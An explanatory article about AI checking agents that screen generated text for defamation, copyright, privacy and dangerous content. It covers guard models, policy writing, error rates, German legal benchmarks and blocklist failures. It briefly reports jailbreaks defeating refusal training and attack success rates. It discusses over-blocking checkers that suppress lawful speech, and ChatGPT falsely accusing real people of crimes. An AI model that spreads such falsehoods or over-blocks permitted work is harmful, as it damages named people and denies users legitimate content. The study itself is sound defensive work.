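# LLM agents that check AI outputs for unethical or unlawful content

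## What a checking agent does

Many AI systems include a checker, a component that reads the rest of the system's output and stops harmful, unethical or unlawful material before it reaches a user. A checker may be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier, or a language model instructed to act as an ethics or legal reviewer. The generator is the model or agent whose output the checker reads. The policy is the written statement of what the checker must block and what it must allow.

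A magazine editor might ask an AI assistant to draft a profile of a named businessperson. The draft may accuse the subject of fraud without support from any court or document, which exposes the magazine to a claim for defamation (a false statement that damages someone's reputation). It may also copy paragraphs from another publication or reveal private data, such as a home address or a diagnosis. If the subject made a fortune in explosives, the draft may explain a process well enough for a reader to repeat it. The magazine's checking agent has to watch for all four problems, which require different kinds of knowledge. A program can find copied text by comparing two strings, but it can't tell from the wording of an accusation whether it is true.

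Publishers already build systems of this sort. The Belgian publisher Mediahuis is experimenting with a chain in which one agent writes a news story, a legal agent and a fact-checking agent read it, and a human reviews and publishes the result (Tobitt, *Mediahuis trials use of AI agents to carry out ‘first-line’ news reporting*). ClearDraft has a narrower role, scanning drafts for patterns of legal risk and leaving complex cases to the newspapers' lawyers (Willix, *News UK calls investment in AI legal clearance platform a ‘win’*). Some outlets publish much faster. RuntimeWire, a US outlet, published a story about six minutes after its founder fed a conference transcript into the system (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news*). The amount of human review varies between such outlets, and where there is little, the checking agent may be the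 last to read a story before it is published.

### The path of one output

The editor's request goes to the generator, which writes a draft. The surrounding software holds the draft back and sends it to the checker with the policy and sometimes the original request. The checker returns one of four verdicts, often with a score and a reason, and the software acts on it. If the verdict is a pass, the editor receives the draft unchanged. If it is a block, the editor gets a refusal or a notice instead. If it is a rewrite, a model revises the offending passage and the new version is checked again. If it is an escalation, the draft goes to a stronger checker or to a person, at the magazine probably a lawyer.

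A system may use only some of these. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) describes ComplianceAgent, a checker in which a language model scores each text from 0 (a grave violation) to 1 (full compliance). Ordinary code then compares the score with 0.80. A text above that mark passes after a single model call. Any other text is rewritten up to three times, and if no rewrite scores above the mark, the case goes to a human reviewer, with high priority when the last score is under 0.40. A flagged text takes 5 to 11 model calls, and the system never blocks a text outright. The evaluation covered only the scoring, so it is not yet known whether the rewrites preserve the original meaning. This would matter a good deal for the profile, because changing "was convicted of" to "faced allegations of" lowers the legal risk but makes the article wrong.

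The checker is separate from the generator's refusal training. Developers train most language models to refuse dangerous requests, and that training acts inside the model while it writes. It can fail under a jailbreak, a request worded so that following instructions conflicts with avoiding harm. A separate checker reads the finished text and can stop it even when the training has failed. The magazine can also keep the same checker when it changes generators, and can rewrite the policy without retraining a model. The magazine's most common problem is defamation, which refusal training does little to prevent. A request for a profile of a businessperson gives the generator no reason to refuse, and the defamatory sentence appears only in the answer.

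For the same reason, it matters which text the checker reads. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) treats checking requests and checking responses as two distinct tasks. In its example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The request is safe, but the response is not. A check on the request can save the computation needed to generate a bad answer, but it can't detect problems in what the generator then writes. A check on the output covers that text but has no information about what the user wanted it for.

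Reading the request along with the response gives the checker more context, and some evidence suggests this helps. *AutoDefense* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often deliberate attempts to obtain harmful output succeeded on GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date. This attack success rate was 55.74% without a checker, 29.44% when Llama Guard read only responses, and 21.28% when it also read requests. But the paper's own multi-agent checker leaves out the request, because a jailbreak that fooled the generator might fool the checker too. Other designs, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, use one check on the generator's input and another on its output.

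### Three kinds of checker

A rule-based filter uses word lists, patterns such as the format of a bank account number, or text matching against known documents. It costs little to run, it gives the same verdict every time, and an editor can see exactly which rule was triggered. In the profile, it would catch a paragraph copied word for word from a rival's archive, but it would miss that "he always knew where the pension money went" accuses someone of a crime. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared four filters for cleaning training data, including a word blocklist, with three guard models. The filters missed the categories that the guard models flagged most, which were intellectual property, privacy and political speech. This is weak evidence about the best that rules can do, because those filters were not built to vet magazine copy, but two of the missed categories are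 among the magazine's four concerns.

A guard model is trained to classify text as allowed or not allowed under a policy. Llama Guard, which Meta fine-tuned from a 7-billion-parameter language model, works in the usual way. Its input has four parts: the policy as a numbered list of categories, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the required output format. It then produces "safe" or "unsafe" and, for unsafe text, the categories violated. The probability of that first word serves as a score. The 2023 version came with six categories, covering violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, drugs, self-harm and criminal planning. These include the dangerous instructions in the profile but not defamation, copied text or private data. Llama Guard 4 has categories for privacy and intellectual property, according to the newsletter Turing Post.

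It is unclear whether a deployer can simply add the missing categories. Inan and colleagues report success with new policies placed in the prompt, but *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety evaluation, lists every Llama Guard version as lacking support for user-defined categories. The model probably accepts any policy text but works best on the policy it was trained on. Guard models also disagree with one another, so two magazines using different ones could get different verdicts on the same draft. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* reports a kappa of 0.604 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Llama Guard's kappa was only 0.340 with MD-Judge and 0.301 with Qwen3Guard.

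A reviewing agent is a general language model instructed to act as a safety, ethics or legal reviewer within a larger system. It needs no special training because its policy is in the prompt. In ComplianceAgent, one open-weight model serves in turn as scorer, editor, technical writer and case officer, and adapting the checker to another body of law requires changing documents and prompts but not code. A reviewing agent can also weigh context and give reasons, which a lawyer will want. But its reference library may contribute less than a buyer would assume. ComplianceAgent has an index of 847 passages from thirteen legal instruments, but when scoring, the model receives only a summary of three of them, the same three for every text.

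Guard models and reviewing agents overlap. *A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content* (Purpura, Chen and Shinde, 2026) describes a checker built at the bank Capital One that works through requirements one at a time, much as a compliance officer would, but uses small models that the researchers trained for the task. It first narrows a list of 460 requirements to the 50 that seem most relevant to a draft. A language model then checks whether the draft violates each one and gives a justification. One requirement is that an advertisement for an account with a temporary fee waiver must state when the fee begins.

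### From comment moderation to guardian agents

Checking agents developed from tools for moderating what people write. *YouthSafe* (2025) traces learned output filters back to simple yes-or-no classifiers built with standard machine-learning methods. In 2017 a team at Google released Perspective API, which scored online comments for toxicity. The New York Times planned to use it to open most of its articles to comments. By 2021 Perspective was handling about 500 million requests a day, according to OODA Loop. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a moderation classifier that OpenAI trained partly on its production traffic.

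Such tools worked poorly when developers put them around chat assistants. Inan and colleagues objected that none distinguished risks posed by the user from risks posed by the assistant, that each enforced one fixed policy, that deployers could not retrain them, and that the underlying models were small. Guard models built on language models addressed these problems, though *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most still needed retraining or relabelling for a new category, and proposes a model that accepts unfamiliar categories. Perspective itself closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a standalone tool as one reason.

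Checking also became a role in multi-agent systems. The COMPASS framework includes an ethics agent alongside ComplianceAgent, and *SafeScientist* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated research system with an ethics reviewer that reads papers before release.

The research firm Gartner coined the industry term "guardian agents", which covers such components. Gartner's *Guardian Agents will Capture 10-15% of the Agentic AI Market by 2030* (2025) sorts them into reviewers, which examine AI output for accuracy and acceptable use; monitors, which track what agents do; and protectors, which adjust or block actions and permissions. The term is therefore broader than "checker", and a product sold under it may not check outputs. According to IT Brew's *Guardian agents are here and ready to disrupt the market* (2026), Gartner puts spending on guardian agents at under 1% of companies'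 budgets for AI agents and expects 5–7% by 2028. Gartner's analysts add that guardian agents need independent oversight, including tamper-proof logs, because they can introduce errors of their own.

### Counting the errors

A checker can err in two ways. A miss is harmful or unlawful output that it lets through, and a false alarm is acceptable output that it flags. Suppose the magazine's assistant writes 10,000 passages in a year, of which 100 break the policy. These invented counts describe a fairly good checker:

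| | Harmful | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Let through | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate, the share of all outputs that are harmful before any checking, is 1% in this example, or 100 of 10,000. Recall is the share of harmful outputs that the checker flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, here 90 of 288, or 31%. The checker wrongly flags only 2% of acceptable outputs, but more than two thirds of its flags are false alarms. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, does not reveal this problem. It is 97.9% for this checker and would be 99% for one that passed everything.

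The cause is the base rate. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of acceptable outputs that the checker flags, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Real base rates can be far below 1%. In a sample of user prompts, Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% and hateful content involving threats in 0.017%. At a base rate of 0.04%, the checker in the table would have a precision of under 2%, with no change in its recall. For the same reason, a precision figure from a test set rarely carries over to a newsroom. ComplianceAgent scored 100% on precision and recall, but ten of its fifteen test texts were violations. Because only five were acceptable, the result is statistically compatible with wrongly flagging as many as 43% of acceptable texts in general.

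Most checkers produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an output is flagged. (ComplianceAgent's scale is reversed, so it flags low scores.) A lower threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms. The right setting may differ by task. The tests in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) used the same guard model with a threshold of 0.5 for requests and 0.8 for responses. The choice hardly matters when violations are blunt. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault got identical verdicts at every threshold they tried from 0.05 to 0.85, because their violations were statements such as a threat to launch cyberattacks, and no text scored between those values. Their test did not include harder cases, such as a profile that hints at fraud.

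Whoever buys or builds the magazine's checker has three questions to answer. The first is whether it reduces harm, measured by how much less bad text reaches readers once the checker is in place. Recall alone doesn't show this, because the generator's refusals and the editor's own reading already remove some bad text. The second is what it wrongly stops. An accurate, well-documented sentence about a fraud conviction looks much like a defamatory one, and it may be the sentence the profile most needs. The third is who is responsible for its errors: the developer that made the model or the checker, the deployer (here, the magazine), or the editor who relied on its approval.

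## Deciding what the checker should stop

The magazine can't count the checker's misses or false alarms until it has a written policy that defines which verdicts are right. It is easy to write a policy that sounds sensible but decides very few cases. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) gives "avoid medical advice" as an example of a norm that is hard to turn into criteria a machine can apply. "Do not publish anything defamatory" has the same weakness. A checker given only that sentence has to use its own definition of defamation, which the magazine won't know.

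### Writing an entry

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* gives advice on writing policies for an open-weight model that is given the policy in its prompt. It recommends four parts: an instruction that fixes the form of the answer, definitions, criteria for what does and does not violate the policy, and four to six short borderline examples, including both violations and acceptable content. Writers should avoid words like "generally", state which rule takes priority when two conflict, and send ambiguous cases to a person. A magazine's policy also needs exceptions, and it needs to specify a jurisdiction because publishing law differs between countries.

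Here is an entry for accusations in the businessperson's profile. It assumes the software sends the checker the reporter's source file (judgments, documents, interview notes) along with the draft.

| Part | Text of the entry |
|---|---|
| Category | D1. Unsupported accusation against a living person or a company |
| Instruction | Compare every accusation in the draft with the source file. Return "pass", "block" or "escalate", with the rule number and the sentence. |
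| Definitions | Accusation: any statement, hint or question from which an ordinary reader would conclude that the subject committed a crime, acted dishonestly or is unfit for their work. Support: a judgment, official finding or signed statement in the source file that makes the same point at the same strength. Rumours and other publications' reports are not support. |
| Block | D1.a: an accusation without support. D1.b: an accusation stronger than its support. |
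| Pass | D1.c: an accusation that matches its support. D1.d: an opinion about facts that the draft states. |
| Examples to block | "He always knew where the pension money went" (the file has nothing on the pension fund). "A court convicted him of fraud in 2019" (the file shows a charge that prosecutors dropped). |
| Examples to pass | "A court convicted him of fraud in 2019" (the file holds the judgment). "Three finance directors left in two years, and he sounds impossible to work for" (the file confirms the departures). |
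| Exceptions | Pass an accurate report of what someone said in open court or in Parliament, if the draft names the occasion and the file holds the transcript. |
| Jurisdiction | England and Wales. Escalate if the subject lives abroad. |
| Escalate | The support is anonymous, under appeal or in a foreign language. |
| Precedence | If two rules apply, use the stricter verdict: block, then escalate, then pass. |

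The sentence about the conviction is an example of both what to stop and what to allow, because the right verdict depends on what is in the file. The checker only has to compare two texts, which is much easier for a language model than deciding whether an accusation is true. However, it will block a true accusation that the reporter failed to document and pass a false one that rests on a bad document. This is probably a good trade-off for a magazine, because English law makes the publisher prove the truth of a defamatory statement, so an editor would want the document anyway.

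The entry is roughly 400 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). OpenAI suggests 400 to 600, although the model can handle about 10,000. OpenAI also reports that accuracy drops slightly but meaningfully when one prompt contains several policies, so the magazine might do better to check defamation, copyright, privacy and dangerous instructions in separate calls, though this would cost more.

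Some checkers infer the policy from examples that people have labelled, without reading the policy itself. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes traditional classifiers this way. For these checkers, the entry serves as instructions for the labellers.

### Unlawful and unethical content

A verdict of "unlawful" is a prediction about what a court in a particular country would decide. The magazine can't change the legal standard, and a lawyer can say whether the prediction was reasonable. No prediction is needed where a law prescribes a word list. A verdict of "unethical" applies a standard that the magazine chose and can revise at any time, and no court will correct it. Unlawful and unethical content also overlap less than one might expect. A profile that describes in detail how the subject's brother killed himself may be lawful but cruel. Printing a leaked memo about the emptied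 pension fund may infringe copyright or breach a confidence, yet many editors would think it wrong to hold it back.

Language models tend to merge unethical and unlawful content, which von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, calls "scope drift". In one test, models had to decide whether German social media posts broke section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code, on incitement to hatred. With simple prompting, most of the models also flagged posts about Holocaust denial, sometimes when a post only mentioned it, although a different subsection covers it. Von Cossel attributes this to training data that teach models to detect toxicity in general. In one German dataset, labels for toxicity outnumber labels for illegality by about nine to one.

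*A Novel Dataset for Classifying German Hate Speech Comments with Criminal Relevance* (Kums, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) uses labels that six public prosecutors gave to 351 online comments. Under the resulting labels, a bare call for foreigners, Turks or Muslims to get out is lawful, but a comment that Muslims should be shot is not. A magazine may well refuse to print either in its own voice, but its reason for refusing the first would be house policy, not criminal law.

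The policy should keep legal and ethical entries separate and give them different verdict labels. A legal flag should name a law and a country and go to a lawyer. An ethical flag should go to an editor who has the authority to overrule it. If both are labelled "harmful", the lawyer will spend time on matters of taste, and an editor will eventually approve a real legal risk after mistaking it for a matter of taste.

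### Facts outside the text

For most legal categories, the draft contains only part of what a court would need to know.

| Category | What a checker can see in the text | What lies outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation | An identifiable person, a damaging statement, whether it is a claim of fact or an opinion | Whether the claim is true, what the publisher can prove, what the writer knew |
| Copyright | Wording shared with another work, if the checker has that work | Who owns the work, whether the magazine has a licence, whether the copyright has expired |
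| Privacy | An address, a diagnosis, an account number | Whether the person consented, whether the information was already public |
| Hate speech | The group under attack, an insult, a call for violence | The speaker's intent and history, the audience, the country |
| Regulated advice | A recommendation to buy a share, take a drug or bring a lawsuit | Whether the adviser has a licence, the reader's circumstances, the country |

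German defamation law shows how much can depend on the right-hand column. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher, 2026) explains that section 185 covers insult, section 186 covers a disparaging claim of fact that nobody can prove true, and section 187 covers a claim that the speaker knows to be false. The same sentence about the pension fund could be lawful or fall under section 186 or 187. Researchers label German posts with a scheme of up to six yes-or-no questions that a reader can answer from the text. The scheme stops when a post makes a disparaging claim of fact, because a court would have to take evidence.

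In the other categories, too, the checker may need facts that are not in the text. A paragraph that matches a rival's archive may be one the magazine paid to reprint. The subject may have told the reporter about a diagnosis because they wanted it published. Kums and colleagues discuss a Nazi-era cry against communists that prosecutors would not assume was criminal without looking into the author's profile and history. Whether regulated advice is lawful can depend on who gives it. The US Investment Advisers Act exempts genuine newspapers and news magazines of general circulation from its definition of an adviser, so "sell the shares now" may be lawful in the profile but may require registration when a chatbot says it to a paying client.

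Web search can fill some of these gaps. Mozilla.ai built checkers for answers to refugees and asylum seekers, and *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) reports that checkers without tools often approved claims they could not verify, such as whether an aid organisation existed. In a session where 35 people compared checkers with and without search, the two kinds agreed on 90% of verdicts, though search exposed a factual error that the other checker had missed. Some of the agreement may be due to models that hardly searched. GPT-5 Nano made 0.2 tool calls per run, compared with 4.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Search won't find a licence or a signed consent form that exists only in the magazine's own files, so the software has to supply those, as it supplies the source file for D1.

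### How well models recognise legal categories

Several recent studies test models against specific sections of the German Criminal Code. Gnadt and colleagues used 3,263 German tweets, about 13% of which were labeled as breaking sections 185 to 187. They report macro-F1, which averages the F1 for punishable posts with the F1 for the rest. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low when either is low. A checker that passed every tweet would score a macro-F1 of about 0.47.

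The best prompted model in the main experiments, Gemma-4 26B, scored 0.733. It caught 74% of the punishable posts, but more than half of its flags were false alarms. Across the four open-weight models, the best set-ups missed 26% to 57% of punishable posts. Gnadt and colleagues conclude that such models can sort posts for human review but should not moderate alone.

Training helps. A majority vote of nine fine-tuned models won the competition built on this dataset (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026, *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026*). It scored 0.83 on the hidden test posts, compared with 0.74 for the best entry from Gnadt and colleagues.

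These scores are weak evidence of how well a model would handle the magazine's main problem. The labelling scheme leaves claims of fact undecided, such as a politely stated but invented fraud conviction, so the benchmark mostly measures whether a model can recognise a punishable insult.

It is less clear how much legal detail the policy needs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.440 when the prompt gave only the numbers and titles of the sections, which is lower than the score for passing everything. It scored 0.716 when it answered the six questions one at a time with similar labelled posts as examples. That comparison changes two things at once. The models also ran with their reasoning modes off, so it probably understates what a current model can do with a bare instruction. Still, three of the four open-weight models also did best with separate questions. *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024)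 found that models often failed to use the laws supplied to them and relied on what they had learned in pretraining.

Detailed instructions seem to matter less when the standard is closer to everyday judgement. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) had models apply the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky, and 95–96% of verdicts stayed the same however detailed the instructions were. This is probably because models can already judge fairly well what a social network would remove, but not what German courts would treat as insult.

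Von Cossel tested whether the form of the policy matters as well as its content. One version of the checker received a one-line instruction. Another received the statute, definitions and the logic connecting them, all as text. In the third, a legal researcher drew the offence as a decision tree, a model answered a narrow yes-or-no question at each end point, and ordinary code combined the answers. One post called ethnic Germans "potatoes" and said they deserved to be wiped out. In the worked analysis, the post calls for violence and targets a national group, but it fails the requirement that the statement could disturb the public peace, because the majority population does not face a realistic threat of exclusion. That alone means the post is not punishable under this subsection.

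The results for four of the six models were:

| Model | One-line instruction: precision | One-line instruction: recall | Decision tree: precision | Decision tree: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.14 |

Supplying the text of the law helped little, with precision between 0.29 and 0.49. The decision tree sharply reduced false alarms, but with GPT-5 mini it missed 86% of violations, because one wrong "no" at a required step clears a post. Drawing and refining the tree took seven to eight hours, which is manageable for a magazine with a handful of legal entries.

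There are reasons to discount the good figures somewhat. Von Cossel is affiliated with the company behind the method, the models date from 2024 and 2025, and the test excluded posts on which the human labellers disagreed. GPT-4o's precision with the tree fell to 0.62 on 102 posts labelled by a legal expert, only nine of which were violations.

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a much wider test, covering 19 guard models and more than 100,000 examples. The researchers collected more than 150 safety policies from eight domains, including social media, finance and law, and extracted over 400 risk categories and 1,000 rules. They used language models with weak safety training to write texts that break each rule, then made acceptable versions on the same topics.

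Performance varied widely by category. On rules from Instagram, the average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. On rules drawn from the EU's data protection regulation, WildGuard caught 90% of violations, while Llama Guard 4 caught 3% even though it has a privacy category, so a category's name is evidently a poor guide to what a model will flag under it. Newer versions of a model don't always improve in every category. Between the first and fourth Llama Guard, the F1 for misinformation on the Instagram rules rose from 0.045 to 0.692, but the fourth version did slightly worse than the third on hate speech.

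The guard models also tended to let violations through. On social media, their average precision was 0.701 and their average recall was 0.479, so they missed more than half of the violations. About half of the examples were violations, a far higher share than a newsroom would see. The prompted models in von Cossel's test instead caught nearly everything but also flagged a great deal of lawful speech. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but a magazine that replaces a guard model with a prompted reviewer should expect the kind of error to change as well as the number.

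### Whose standard the checker applies

All of these scores treat human labels as correct, but human labellers disagree. In the dataset that von Cossel used, two paid labellers with detailed guidelines disagreed on 132 of 1,000 posts. Kums and colleagues had two trained groups label another 839 comments, and kappa agreement within the groups was 0.608 and 0.811 before discussion. Some of this disagreement comes from asking people one large question. *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues, 2022) found that laypeople label consistently when a legal test is broken into simpler decisions.

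Better questions can't remove a disagreement about the standard itself. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) sets out competing definitions. A 2018 definition by Founta and colleagues includes language meant to humiliate people on grounds such as disability, gender or sexual orientation. The code of conduct between the European Commission and technology companies covers only public incitement to violence or hatred, on grounds such as race, religion and national origin. A column that mocks disabled people is hate speech under the 2018 definition but not under the code. A more accurate model would not settle this, so the magazine has to choose a definition and write it down.

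If a deployer doesn't decide what the checker should stop, the outcome depends on which model it chooses. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) audited how checkers treat reclaimed slurs, words that members of a group have taken back for their own use. Results varied greatly between systems that a buyer might think interchangeable, and whether a model was built for moderation did not predict how well it did. GPT-4o had the highest F1 among general models. Among moderation models, Google's ShieldGemma did best and WildGuard did worst. Supplying a definition helped by moving verdicts towards the stated criteria, but it did not improve the models' reading of the text. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard could not be steered in this way, so a deployer who finds a bias in them has few ways to correct it.

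The role given to a reviewing agent can change its verdicts. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) assigned personality types to four language models and asked them to label hate speech. Both the model and the personality strongly affected the labels, and on one dataset Ministral-8B often disagreed with the reference label in 70% or more of cases. These were small models, and a newsroom is unlikely to give its checker a personality type, but it may well write "you are a strict ethics reviewer" and should test that line as it would any other rule.

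The errors affect some of the people who write or appear in the texts more than others. *Policy Over Purpose* found that performance varied across the three slurs it examined, and so across the communities that use them. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five commercial moderation services and found that they both over-moderate and under-moderate hate speech against particular groups and variations in language. The Mozilla.ai checkers scored responses differently when given the same policy in English and in Farsi. The policies behind the *POLY-GUARD* benchmark come mostly from Western institutions and global platforms, so a good score on it is weak evidence of how well a checker will work in other regions. If the magazine quotes people in dialect or publishes in several languages, it needs test examples in each. Until it has them, it should send those passages to someone who speaks the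 language.

### Broad or narrow

Under a broad policy, the checker stops anything that might cause harm. One argument for it is that a missed problem can do more harm than a false alarm. The magazine can't take back a home address once readers have seen it, whereas a false alarm may take up only a few minutes of an editor's time. A magazine that sells in many countries also has reason to write its policy to fit the strictest law among them. A broad policy also suits a checker whose flags all go to a person. Gnadt and colleagues counted undecided posts as not punishable, but call the opposite choice defensible for a system that only selects posts for human review.

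One reason to keep the policy narrow is to limit false alarms. On the posts labelled by the legal expert, GPT-4o with the full legal text in its prompt wrongly flagged 22 of 93 lawful posts. With the decision tree, it wrongly flagged five and missed one of the nine violations. If those rates held for the magazine's 10,000 passages, of which 100 break the policy, the legal text would produce about 2,340 false alarms a year and the tree about 530. The real numbers would differ because magazine copy is not like social media posts, but an editor who reads 23 false alarms for every real violation is unlikely to read the next flag carefully.

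Over-blocking also harms people outside the magazine. A checker that stops every slur silences people who use a reclaimed word about themselves, often while describing abuse they have received. If it stops every accusation, it protects the businessperson convicted of fraud and harms the pensioners who lost money. It can also block whole subjects, because accurate reporting on suicide, extremism or sexual abuse uses the same words as the material the policy is meant to stop.

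A reasonable compromise is to block only what an entry defines precisely and to escalate a wider range of doubtful cases. It also helps to define entries by what a passage does rather than by its topic. For example, OpenAI's sample policy on dangerous activities for teenagers allows news reports about injuries from viral challenges if they lack details that a reader could copy. A similar entry for the profile would let the magazine describe how its subject made a fortune in explosives, which factories they bought and who died in them, and would block only the steps for making the explosives.

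## Checking with fixed rules and text matching

Some parts of the magazine's policy can be checked without a language model. A rule-based filter works when the policy prohibits particular patterns of characters, such as bank account numbers, but it works badly when the problem is how readers will interpret the text.

### From word lists to copy matching

The simplest rule is a word list. The program puts the draft into lower case, splits it into words and looks each one up. To catch accusations, the magazine might list "fraud", "embezzled", "thief" and "bribe". The filter would then pass "He always knew where the pension money went", which contains none of these words, and flag "A court cleared him of fraud", which contains one. Some lists weight each word by severity. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), which describes a large collection of web text for training models, used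 such a list to score web addresses.

A regular expression describes a format instead of a word. For example, `[A-Z]{1,2}\d[A-Z\d]? \d[A-Z]{2}` matches most UK postcodes by looking for one or two letters, a digit, an optional letter or digit, a space, a digit and two letters. In "He lives alone at 3 Quarry Row, Leeds LS99 9ZZ", it finds "LS99 9ZZ". It would also find the postcode of the company's head office and miss "the last house before the quarry gate". Patterns work better on numbers with built-in check digits. An international bank account number is valid only if a fixed calculation on it, ending in a division by 97, leaves a remainder of 1, so only about one in 97 random strings in the right format passes. A diagnosis has no format, so the magazine would need a list of diseases, which would also flag a sentence about the subject's donations to cancer research.

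A name block is a word list of people's names. If the magazine added the businessperson's name, the filter would stop every sentence containing it, true or false, but let through a false accusation against "the man who owns the quarry".

Copy matching looks for long word sequences that the draft shares with a protected text. The program splits the protected text into overlapping sequences of, say, ten words, stores them, and checks whether any ten-word sequence in the draft is among them. Suppose a rival published the sentence "The company that he built from a single shed in 1974 now employs four thousand people." Its 16 words contain seven ten-word sequences. All seven match if the draft repeats the sentence exactly, but none match if the draft says "small shed" instead of "single shed", because the changed word falls in all seven. Five-word sequences would still catch the altered sentence,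 with seven of twelve matching, but they would also flag stock phrases such as "at the end of the".

The storage is cheap. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a copy filter for an 800-gigabyte training set that took up only 1.6 gigabytes. It used a Bloom filter, an array of *m* bits that all start at zero. To store a sequence, the program computes *k* positions from it and sets those bits to one. To look up a sequence, it checks the same *k* positions. A single zero proves that the sequence is not in the store. If every bit is one, the sequence is probably there, though other sequences may have set those bits by chance. With *N* stored sequences, the probability of such a false match is about

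(1 − e^(−*kN*/*m*))^*k*.

A magazine checking against 100,000 articles of 1,000 words each would need to store about 100 million sequences, which would take up 250 megabytes at 20 bits per sequence. With *k* = 14, each lookup would have a 0.007% chance of a false match, or about one for every 30 passages of 500 words. Searching the articles themselves would then remove the false matches. Ippolito and colleagues saved space by storing only sequences that occurred more than once, since models are most likely to memorise repeated text. The magazine couldn't do that, because a rival's article may appear in the archive only once.

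### Advantages of fixed rules

Rules are fast enough to run on everything. The RefinedWeb team filtered by web address before any step that needed heavy computation, and the filter that Ippolito and colleagues built does a lookup for every token the generator proposes. A magazine could run all of its rules on each draft with very little computation and call a model only on the text that passes.

A rule always gives the same verdict on the same text, so its verdicts are easy to defend later. A log entry might record that postcode rule P3, in the version dated 4 May, matched "LS99 9ZZ" in the second paragraph. A lawyer can show that entry to a court, and an auditor can rerun the rule and get the same result. A reviewing agent's reasons may be more informative, but they are also generated text and may not describe how the agent reached its verdict.

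If a rule is wrong, the filter will make the same mistake on every draft until someone changes the list. But a single edit fixes the mistake everywhere, which is rarely true of a trained model.

### Harmless text that matches

The best-documented failure of a word list comes from filtering training data. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines C4, a collection of English web pages that Google researchers used to train language models. C4's makers discarded any page that contained any word from a public list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the collection without that step and studied what the list had removed.

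They sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law and politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity. In a small hand-checked sample, 22% of the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, and some discussed same-sex marriage.

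The list also removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. These figures are less certain than they look because a statistical model trained on tweets assigned the dialects. They also don't show how many of the removed pages were harmless. Still, the gap of nearly seven to one between African American and White-aligned English is large, and Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to build web datasets.

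The list removed about 8% of pages but 21% of the text, so the removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the ones that stayed. This is probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. If one word in 10,000 is on the list, a 200-word caption has a 2% chance of triggering the filter and a 5,000-word profile has a 39% chance, so a magazine that blocks on any single match will mostly block its longest articles.

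In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT would not produce certain personal names. *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (Willison, 2024) lists six: David Mayer, Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. According to 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer*, the app showed an error message and ended the chat, even when the user spelled a name backwards and asked for it to be read from right to left. The block affected only the consumer apps, not OpenAI's API, which suggests that the filter was in the software around the model. A report in the AI Incident Database describes the block as a hard-coded filter that stops output before it reaches the user.

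ChatGPT had made false and damaging statements about at least some of the people whose names were blocked. TechSpot reports that it said Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower. It also said that Turley, a law professor, was involved in a sexual harassment scandal that never happened. The journalist Benj Edwards dates the filter to April 2023, after OpenAI settled with Hood. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* called that explanation speculation, and Edwards defended it in the comments. OpenAI soon unblocked "David Mayer" but, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*, left the others blocked.

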